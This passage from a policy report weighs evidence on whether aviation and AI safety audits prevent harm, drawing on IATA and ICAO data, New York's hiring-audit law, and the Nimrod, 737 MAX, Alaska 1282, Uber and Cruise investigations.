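Neither factor seems to explain the whole gap. Among jets alone, non-members had about three times the members' accident rate. Members also had the lower rate in six of IATA's eight regions, including North America (0.99 against 5.54 for non-members). In Asia-Pacific, members had the higher rate (1.08 against 0.50). These figures cover one year, and some regional groups had very few accidents.

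Airlines that are on the registry but don't belong to IATA offer a rough check on the audit's effect. According to IATA (2026), every member that can have the audit is already on the registry. Treating all members as registered and subtracting their totals from the registry's leaves the audited non-members with 10 accidents in about 2.9 million flights over 2024 and 2025. That is between three and four per million, no better than the rate of about 2.5 for unregistered airlines. Ten accidents are too few to show that the audit doesn't help these airlines, and small errors in assigning flights to airlines would change the result. But the comparison suggests that much of the registry's good record comes from whatever else IATA members have in common.

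Deaths are an even less reliable measure. IATA's fatality risk combines the number of fatal accidents with the share of people on board who died. For unregistered airlines it was 0.00 per million flights in 2024, so nearly all of that year's risk came from registered ones. In 2025 the risk for unregistered airlines rose to 0.45, compared with 0.17 worldwide.

IATA's comparison doesn't adjust for wealth, region and aircraft type together. A better study would follow airlines before and after they joined the registry and compare them with similar airlines that joined later.

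A company choosing an airline for its staff can reasonably prefer a registered one, whether the audit made the airline safer or only identified it as safe. A regulator considering compulsory audits needs to know which, because airlines audited only under compulsion may not resemble those that volunteered. Similarly, a control centre choosing an air traffic adviser could reasonably prefer one from an audited maker, but an authority deciding whether every maker needs an audit would need to know whether the audits themselves improve safety.

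### ICAO's audits of governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, audits the governments that oversee airlines. Its auditors check, for example, whether a country has up-to-date aviation law and enough qualified inspectors, and whether it makes airlines correct safety problems. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, describes a list of 790 audit questions. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers to the auditors' satisfaction. The world average is about 69%.

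Countries with better audit scores tend to have fewer accidents. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) described an ICAO analysis that linked regional accident rates to weak licensing, surveillance and correction of safety problems. According to the foundation, ICAO reported a similar correlation a few years later. The pattern is still visible. In 2024, ICAO's two regions in sub-Saharan Africa scored 36% and 38% for resolving safety issues, while its European and North Atlantic region scored 70%. African airlines had more than eight times the accident rate of European ones in 2021–25.

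Wealth could explain a link between compliance and safety, because poor countries may have both weak regulators and worse airports. Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, tested this and found that fatality rates fell as compliance with ICAO standards rose, regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts that vary a lot. They again found a relationship between compliance and fatalities, but also that fatality rates varied with national income and population.

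This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of rates, but it concerns the quality of oversight, not the effect of auditing it. Good oversight could prevent accidents even if ICAO's audits did nothing to improve it. Changes in a country's score after an audit are more useful for judging the audits themselves.

Between 2014 and 2024, ICAO compared 89 pairs of successive audits. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO considers this a sign that its programme works. But if every score were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would happen about 29% of the time. ICAO also considers a country's reported progress when planning visits, and countries can request or postpone them, so the countries in the comparison may not be typical.

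The average score of 159 countries rose from 62.5% to 68.7% over the same decade. Aviación al Día gives a global average of 69.8% for 2025. Countries improved much more in some areas than in others:

| What ICAO scored | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Surveillance of airlines and others | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% |

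Governments got better at writing rules and setting staff qualification and training requirements, but made little progress in getting known safety problems fixed, which is the part most likely to prevent an accident. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* still lists fixing known problems among the greatest weaknesses.

ICAO also compares the number of fatal accidents with a projection, which applies the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999, the year the audits began, to the growing traffic of later years. The actual number was far below the projection. But this method assumes that the accident rate would never have fallen any lower without the audits. Aircraft technology improved over the same period, and ICAO acknowledges that it contributed.

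### Reviews of safety management systems

IOSA and ICAO audits assess, among other things, how organisations manage safety. Many countries now require airlines to have safety management systems, so it would help to know whether these systems prevent accidents.

*Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) reviewed studies of management systems for protecting workers. Of more than 4,000 papers, 13 met the review's criteria. Only three of these had comparison groups, and one was a randomised trial.

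*A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, reports a broader search. It found 2,009 articles, of which 37 met the criteria, and only three of those concerned aviation. Nineteen of the 37 used objective measures, such as accident counts or observed behaviour, while the other 18 relied on what people said about safety in their own organisations. In many such surveys, the same people rated both the management system and its results, so an optimistic manager would make the system look effective.

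Fifteen of the 19 studies with objective measures dealt with workers' safety, and most found some benefit. In two of them, manufacturing or chemical companies with a certified system had significantly lower accident rates. But the studies differed on which parts of a system helped. The only randomised trial did not measure safety outcomes.

That left four studies of industries where accidents are rare but catastrophic, and their results were inconsistent. In a European study, scores from a standard audit of safety management did not predict injuries or leaks of dangerous substances. An American study found no real relationship between everyday safety and rare disasters. A British study of offshore oil and gas found lower accident rates where managers were committed to safety and the company looked after workers' health.

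The American result is a reason not to judge an airline's crash risk by the number of back injuries among its baggage handlers. It is less of a problem for the proposal to count the air traffic adviser's uncaught errors, because each of those could lead directly to a collision.

Thomas overstates the evidence in the summary, writing that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. In the discussion, Thomas concedes that even the latest research can't adequately answer whether they do. Thomas also points out that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, and that some precautions, such as investigating accidents, make sense without one. This is a fair defence of the basic idea, but it is less convincing for a whole system, such as the one with 29 required components that Australia planned for its railways. Thomas warns that adding components could spread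 money and effort too thinly, and without better studies a manager can't tell which ones to drop.

Later work hasn't settled the question. The International Transport Forum's *Safety Management Systems* reports that many experts believe these systems have improved safety management, but that the benefit is hard to demonstrate because suitable statistics are scarce. *The implementation of safety management systems in healthcare* (2025), a systematic review, looked at effectiveness, implementation and experience in five countries. The review was needed because hospitals can't simply rely on aviation's experience when a system has to suit its setting.

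The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's later *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, which is unfinished, covers common deficiencies in airlines' safety management systems. The bureau began it after several investigations found significant problems with how airlines set up and used these systems. This suggests that researchers should measure how well a system works in practice, since merely having one may make little difference.

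### A compulsory AI audit

New York City's law on hiring software shows that even getting an AI audit done can be difficult. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff have had to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias and publish the results.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Most of the employers hired graduates of one university, so the figures may not be typical of the city. The missing reports don't prove that anyone broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

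The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. They compared how often the software selected or favourably scored people from different groups, and only 9 of 386 ratios fell below 0.8, a common warning level for discrimination. Auditors in a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

The city did little to find violations. New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined its enforcement of the hiring law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential ones at the same companies. The city's hotline also misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software. The city agency agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's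 recommendations.

An aviation authority could avoid part of this problem by deciding itself which AI systems need an audit and publishing the list. Anyone could then see which audits were missing, as they can with IATA's registry.

### How the evidence scores

The table applies the four tests of whether a tool works.

| Tool | Do people carry it out? | Does it find faults? | Does it change behaviour? | Does it reduce harm? |
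|---|---|---|---|---|
| IATA's airline audit | Yes, at 450 airlines | Accident rates can't show this | Accident rates can't show this | Possibly; audited airlines have fewer accidents, but may have been safer anyway |
| ICAO's audits of governments | Yes, in 187 countries | Yes; the average country falls short on nearly a third of questions | Somewhat, but less in fixing known problems | Possibly; better oversight goes with fewer deaths, even allowing for wealth |
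| Safety management systems | Often compulsory, but quality varies | Little direct evidence | Mixed results | Probably fewer work injuries; unclear for rare disasters |
| New York's hiring audits | Unclear; few employers published one | Some, though the city missed many possible violations | Little evidence; one employer stopped using such tools for jobs in the city | Unknown |

ICAO's audits have the best evidence across the four tests, partly because ICAO asks countries the same kinds of questions again and publishes the scores that fell as well as those that rose. IATA could make its audit much easier to judge by publishing what its auditors find at each airline and whether the same faults return at the next audit.

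## Three aircraft cases: Nimrod, the 737 MAX and the lost door plug

Accident investigations can sometimes show why an audit or a safety case missed a particular danger. Accident rates can't, though they can show whether audited airlines crash less often. In each of the three cases here, people had assessed risks, carried out audits or written rules for recording their work, and an aircraft still burned, crashed or lost part of its fuselage. None of the aircraft used machine learning. All three cases were chosen because they were failures, so they can't show how often these tools fail.

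### Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published his review in October 2009.

Fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and touched a duct that carried very hot air from the engines. This danger had built up over decades. The original designers put the duct close to fuel tanks. Engineers later extended the duct to feed a cooling system, so it stayed hot for much of a flight. In the 1980s the RAF added air-to-air refuelling, which created a new way for fuel to escape. Each change could easily have seemed acceptable on its own.

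The safety case was a chance to consider them together. Military aircraft had needed one since September 2002, and three organisations worked on the Nimrod's between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave considered this work the best opportunity to catch design flaws that had been dormant for years. But Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes the verdict that it was "a lamentable job from start to finish".

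BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation to do more work. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately kept the number of unresolved hazards from the ministry at the 2004 meeting where it handed over the results. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully enough to notice. The team later had to judge the open hazards itself and rated a fire at the hot duct as tolerable.

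QinetiQ should have caught this, but it hadn't read BAE's reports either. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting and still supported accepting the work. Nobody had settled QinetiQ's role, and the ministry had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Nobody outside BAE had checked the analysis, even though the safety case nominally had an outside reviewer.

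The review said the safety case became paperwork because of a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years (Bruxelles2 (2009) gives the passage). That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By the 3/n rule, even 300,000 hours without such a fire would support only a rate below 1 in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the usual limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner. The record also looked less clean after November 2004, when the same kind of duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake-up call", but nobody reopened the hazard in response.

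The people involved were also short of time and expertise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists organisational causes including pressure to save money, a loss of technical skills, and airworthiness management becoming a part-time duty.

The review named about ten people at the ministry and the two companies. The defence secretary apologised in Parliament, and in 2010 the ministry set up a Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying separately from the people who run the aircraft. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them, and to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none.

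The Nimrod had a safety case and an independent adviser, but the risk assessment and the outside review were both badly done. A regulator who checked only whether the aircraft had a safety case and an adviser would have learned almost nothing.

### How MCAS outgrew its assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At steep nose-up angles, the engines tend to push the nose even higher. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this by tilting the horizontal tail, which lowers the nose. During development, engineers found that they also needed MCAS at low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect.

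| | Early design | Design in service |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | Sharp manoeuvres at high speed | Also at low speed |
| What triggered it | A high angle of attack together with high g-force | A high angle of attack alone |
| Largest tail movement each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX has two sensors for it, but MCAS used only one at a time. After the redesign, one faulty sensor was enough to make MCAS push the nose down in ordinary flight. If the pilots corrected the tail with their electric switches, MCAS could move it again five seconds later.

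Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to notice the movement and counter it within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. Indonesian investigators later pointed out that the rating also meant Boeing did not have to analyse more rigorously how the failure might arise. That analysis might have exposed the optimistic assumption about pilots.

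Boeing reconsidered the hazard when it gave MCAS more authority in 2016. Its engineers kept the rating at "major" and treated repeated activations as no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each one. They had tested pilots' reactions in the simulator by moving the tail, but without the alarms, shaking control column and conflicting speed and height readings that a faulty sensor would also cause.

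A 2012 simulator test provided evidence against the four-second assumption. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS movement and called the result catastrophic, according to the final report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and some of its language is partisan, but Indonesian investigators and the Transportation Department's inspector general independently reached similar conclusions about how Boeing and the FAA had handled the design.

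The inspector general found that Boeing hadn't submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the increase in MCAS's authority. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. The FAA had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing employees acting for the FAA did much of this work under delegated certification. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the committee's five main themes, alongside production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. Some of these employees knew things about MCAS that they didn't tell the agency. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about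 MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

Ending delegation wouldn't have solved the whole problem, though. An FAA engineer who received the same incomplete documents and shared the industry's usual assumption about pilots' reaction times might well have approved them too. The FAA needed to know about the change and have its own evidence about how pilots would react.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing's original risk assessment had been badly done, and the reassessment had adjusted the design without questioning the assessment's weakest assumption. The failure with the ten-second simulator result was different, because someone had done the test and others had disregarded it.

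### The estimate of 15 more crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It told crews to use the existing procedure for a tail stabilizer that moves by itself, but didn't name MCAS.

In early December 2018, FAA engineers estimated that if nobody changed the software, there would be 15.4 more fatal accidents, with roughly 2,900 deaths, over the lifetime of a fleet that they expected to reach about 4,800 aircraft. The House committee discusses this analysis in a section headed "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

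The FAA used a standard method called TARAM, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. To estimate the number of accidents, an analyst multiplies:

- the number of hours the fleet will fly in its remaining life;
- the chance per hour that the fault occurs;
- the chance that the fault, once it occurs, leads to a crash.

Multiplying the result by the average number of people killed in each crash gives the expected deaths.

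A calculation with round figures instead of the FAA's gives a similar result. If the fleet flies 600 million hours and a sensor falsely triggers MCAS once every 400,000 hours, there will be 1,500 false activations. If one crew in 100 fails to cope, 15 of those activations will end in a crash, which is 25 times the rate that regulators allow for a catastrophic failure.

The "one in 100" comes from the FAA's assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would follow the new directive and respond correctly within about ten seconds. If only 90 out of 100 did, the example would give 150 crashes. The sensor's failure rate can come from maintenance records, but nobody had measured how often airline crews would cope with MCAS and the accompanying alarms.

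The one-in-100 figure could be compared with two real flights. MCAS had also misfired on the Lion Air jet's previous flight, when the crew recovered with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, so one of two crews had failed. If the true rate had been one in 100, the chance of a crash in two such flights would have been about 2%. This isn't quite a fair test, since investigators looked at those flights because of the crash, and neither crew had seen the directive. It was still a reason to try the directive on ordinary crews in a simulator before relying on it.

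The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An estimate spread over decades can make such a decision look safer than it is. With the same round figures, 350 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have about one false activation in five months, and about a 1% chance of a crash in that time. An official could therefore reject the risk over the fleet's lifetime but accept it for a few months, provided the figure for pilots was right.

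On March 10, 2019, about three months after the analysis, MCAS misfired on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The pilots began the procedure and cut the electric power to the tail, but then couldn't move it far enough by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Three days later, the FAA grounded the MAX, which stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, normally acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

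Boeing said it had learned "many hard lessons" from the accidents and its own mistakes and had cooperated fully with the committee, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that the FAA defended its certification processes as "well-established" but promised to work on the committee's recommendations.

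After the first crash, the FAA carried out a risk assessment and correctly concluded that the software needed to change. But a number with a decimal point made an untested guess about pilots seem more reliable than it was. If the maker of the invented air traffic adviser let a new version send turn instructions directly to the cockpit, simply reusing the 98% catch rate for controllers in the reassessment would repeat Boeing's mistake.

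### Alaska Airlines 1282: the missing record

The MAX aircraft that crashed matched a design that was dangerous, while the aircraft in the next case was missing four bolts that its design required.

On January 5, 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was climbing through 14,830 feet near Portland, Oregon, when a door plug about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high blew out of its side. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some versions of the 737-9 have an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about three months earlier.

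NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the missing bolts to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. The plug had its bolts when the fuselage arrived from the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. On September 1, 2023, Boeing inspectors found five damaged rivets beside the plug. A Spirit contractor recorded on September 6 that the rivets had been replaced, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over the old ones. The mechanic later reported mistaking the aircraft for another one.

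Workers had to take out the bolts and open the plug to replace the rivets. Boeing's rules required a "removal record" for this. The record lists the steps for putting everything back, cancels the part's earlier approval, and requires a new inspection. On September 17, an entry in the factory's messaging system included a reminder to create the record before opening the plug. By the next morning the plug was open, but nobody had created the record.

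The only experienced member of the door team was on leave that day and the next. On the evening of September 19, with no door team on duty, someone closed the plug without the bolts. Workers then covered it with insulation and a wall panel. The inspector who gave the final approval on September 20 checked the signatures for the rivet work but didn't look at the aircraft. Because no one had recorded the plug's removal, nothing in the paperwork showed that anyone had touched it.

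Investigators had to reconstruct these events from messages, timecards and entry logs. Their best evidence was a photograph that workers had texted to each other while discussing the cabin interior. It shows the closed plug with three of the four bolt positions visible, all empty. Security cameras might have shown who closed the plug, but Boeing kept recordings for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the plug was closed. None of the workers who gave statements said they knew who had opened or closed it.

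Boeing later found documents for 62 other openings or removals of such plugs since 2018, all with removal records. Because Boeing searched records, it could not have found any openings or removals that nobody recorded.

In a statement attached to the report, NTSB member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems at the time could have prevented a similar accident, even if someone had documented the removal and put the bolts back properly. The missing record was one failure in a process that had had problems for a decade.

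### What the earlier audits had found

Boeing's instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions to the record requirement than guidance on when to make a record. The company substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. When Boeing found that workers weren't following the instruction, it tended to clarify or add something, which made the instruction more complicated and presumably harder to follow.

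Both Boeing and the FAA knew about the problem:

- Between 2018 and 2023 the instruction came up in 16 compliance cases. Boeing disclosed nine and the FAA found seven.
- Boeing's own audits repeatedly found unauthorised removals on several production lines.
- From January 2019 to April 2024, employees filed 35 reports about it through Boeing's internal reporting system.
- Boeing sent staff 12 alerts about it between 2020 and 2023.

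The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions, but the problem continued. In June 2023 Boeing began a formal risk assessment of removals under its safety management system, which it had adopted voluntarily. The assessment was still going on when the plug blew out. None of the 15 production workers and managers whom investigators asked could explain what a safety management system was.

The FAA didn't connect the cases through its routine audits. Between October 2022 and September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which referred to the removal instruction. The FAA used a risk-scoring tool to help plan its audits, but the NTSB couldn't establish whether or how the tool took account of earlier findings. The FAA also normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made a ten-year pattern harder to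 see.

After the accident, the FAA spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit. In FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the agency reported problems with how Boeing controlled its manufacturing, parts and products, but gave no totals. The New York Times obtained the figures from an internal presentation:

| Company | Product audits | Failed | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 89 | 33 | 37% |
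| Spirit | 13 | 7 | 54% |

*Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (Axios, 2024) reports these figures, and *Boeing promises to work with employees to correct quality lapses* (Koenig, 2024) cites a separate source who confirmed Boeing's total. One of the checks Boeing failed concerned the door plug. The presentation listed 97 alleged violations by Boeing, according to *FAA audit of Boeing's 737 MAX production process found many issues* (TipRanks).

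That is 1.1 violations per audit, compared with 0.9 in the year before the accident, though the comparison is rough because the audits differed in kind and size. The inspectors before the accident found dozens of problems, but neither they nor Boeing recognised which ones formed a dangerous pattern. The number of findings would therefore have been a poor measure of whether the audits worked.

Boeing replied that most of the violations involved workers not following approved procedures. It promised to go over the instructions with each of them and to add weekly compliance checks. Koenig also reports that Boeing accepted an expert panel's criticism that its safety procedures were too complicated and changed too often. That criticism matters more, because retraining individuals does little to fix an instruction that executives themselves found unwieldy. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, said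 the problems went beyond "paperwork issues" and included how workers managed tools and the order in which they did their work.

The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and supervision for the accident, and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told CBS News that the previous administration and Boeing had taken "their eye off the ball". According to the NTSB, the log was missing, and the audits' warnings led to corrections that didn't work.

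### Boeing's oversight since the accident

Boeing has changed the door plug and the related paperwork. In June 2024 it issued a revised removal instruction, and only people with extra training can now start a removal record. New members of the door team must perform each listed task ten times under supervision. If important work is unfinished, an aircraft can't move to the next position on the line until someone has assessed the risk and planned how to control it.

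The new plug design may do more than any of these rules, because it protects passengers even if someone forgets the record again. It adds two devices that hold the plug in place without the four bolts, and workers can't fit the wall panel until those devices are engaged. The bolts also hang from cords when removed, so anyone can see that they are loose. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start fitting the design to new aircraft in 2026, once it was certified.

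The FAA sent more inspectors to the factories and limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, a cap it later raised. In September 2025 it sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations that included the blowout, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. A 2024 rule requires manufacturers such as Boeing to have a safety management system, and Boeing has until 2027 to comply.

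The most disputed question is who should approve each finished aircraft, which is a separate task from approving the design. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, and the FAA took over issuing these for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. It began handing the job back on September 29, 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Since July 20, 2026, Boeing has been able to issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

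Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, reports that the FAA based the decision on eight months of results from Boeing's staff and its own inspectors, which were similar. The two groups alternated weeks, which was sensible because both should have seen much the same mix of aircraft. If Boeing's staff had been far more lenient, they would probably have found fewer faults. But they knew the FAA was comparing them and may behave differently once the comparison stops. Repeat inspections of a random share of aircraft, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, would keep them under pressure to report faults.

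The comparison also can't reveal faults that both groups miss, such as the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines jet. The FAA was issuing all MAX airworthiness certificates in 2023, so its own inspectors had certified that aircraft, but by then the plug was behind a finished wall. Taking the final check away from Boeing therefore didn't prevent the blowout, and giving it back may make little difference to similar faults. The FAA's stated reason for the change is that its inspectors can spend more time on earlier stages of production, when they could still see whether the bolts are there.

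For new designs, the FAA has kept more of the work itself. When it approved the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, the FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, the areas where MCAS went wrong. It approved the MAX 10 on October 20. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), that approval triggers new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. A 2022 law gives airlines three years from that date to equip their existing MAX aircraft with an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

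The FAA's audit system is changing more slowly. The Transportation Department's inspector general separately found weaknesses in it like those the NTSB described, including trouble spotting repeated problems. In its September 2024 response, the FAA set target dates as late as March 2028 for its improvements. It has therefore returned the final check to Boeing before the deadline for fixing its audits of the company.

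## Three automated driving cases: Uber, Cruise and Tesla

The investigators of the Alaska Airlines blowout had to work from text messages and a chance photograph. Automated cars leave much better evidence because their developers record what the sensors detect and how the software responds. The cars in the next three cases used trained models to recognise objects around them, and all three recorded their crashes in detail. But in each case, the company whose system was involved also held those records.

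### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph. An operator in the driver's seat had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

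| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
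| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough, when she was about 350 feet away. But each time the system reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it treated her as a new object that hadn't moved yet. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently recognised that person as a pedestrian, and it never recognised her as one.

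With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. Uber expected the operator to step in during that second, but the system gave no warning when the delay began. After the delay, even the hardest braking Uber allowed couldn't prevent the collision. Uber hadn't designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

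Uber also recorded the operator. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction then. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the drive. Video from inside the car showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. Investigators could not have checked her statement with only a log of the software's decisions.

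Uber gave the NTSB the data and a playback of the sensor readings. Investigators could check some of the data against the Volvo's own recording modules, and it matched. KQED's *Safety Agency* shows an image from the playback, which the NTSB released with its first findings about two months after the crash.

### What Uber knew before the crash

The log explained the crash well, but Uber could have foreseen most of the problem without it. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The people who trained the operators had identified this hazard and used motorised dummies to prepare them for it. But the software engineers hadn't included jaywalking among the goals the system could assign to a pedestrian, and nobody had made sure that the software or another safeguard dealt with the hazard.

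Uber had also removed two protections. One was the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its braking system would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results with a real car and a dummy. After the crash, Uber solved the interference problem by changing the frequency of its radars.

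The other protection was a second person in the car, until Uber gave both jobs to one operator in autumn 2017, which let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. People pay less attention to automation that usually works, which is also why the controllers in the earlier example missed more of the air traffic adviser's errors.

Uber could have noticed this because a camera filmed every operator. Managers said they checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's videos before the crash. If she often used her phone this way, reviewing even a small random sample of videos each week would probably have caught her eventually.

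The NTSB found that Uber's automated driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risks of road testing. The head of operations covered the safety manager's duties. The board found deficiencies in all four usual parts of a safety management system: policy, risk management, checks on whether precautions work, and training and communication. For example, Uber had a drug-testing policy but didn't test the operator even after the fatal crash.

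The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's drug impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The state had no process for examining a company's safety plans before tests began. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The criminal courts punished only the operator, who had the least control over the system's design. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

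### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her at about 19 mph, stopped, and then drove another 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out as confidential. Exponent found that the car had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do. If it had classified the impact correctly, it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept it from detecting this. It stopped when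 the software detected that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian either, but an attentive one wouldn't have driven on without checking what had happened.

The car had recorded the dragging. A 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but Cruise's staff weren't notified until 6:28. An engineer had already worked out from other data that the car had moved again, and told colleagues at 3:45. More than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the company first met with officials.

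Cruise's representatives planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging unless someone asked. The results depended on the internet connection:

| Who met Cruise on October 3 | What happened in the meeting | When they had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The part with the dragging didn't play, and nobody described it | The same day, as a separate file |
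| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | The two sides disagree about what Cruise showed | October 13 |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The video played properly, and officials asked about the dragging | During the meeting |

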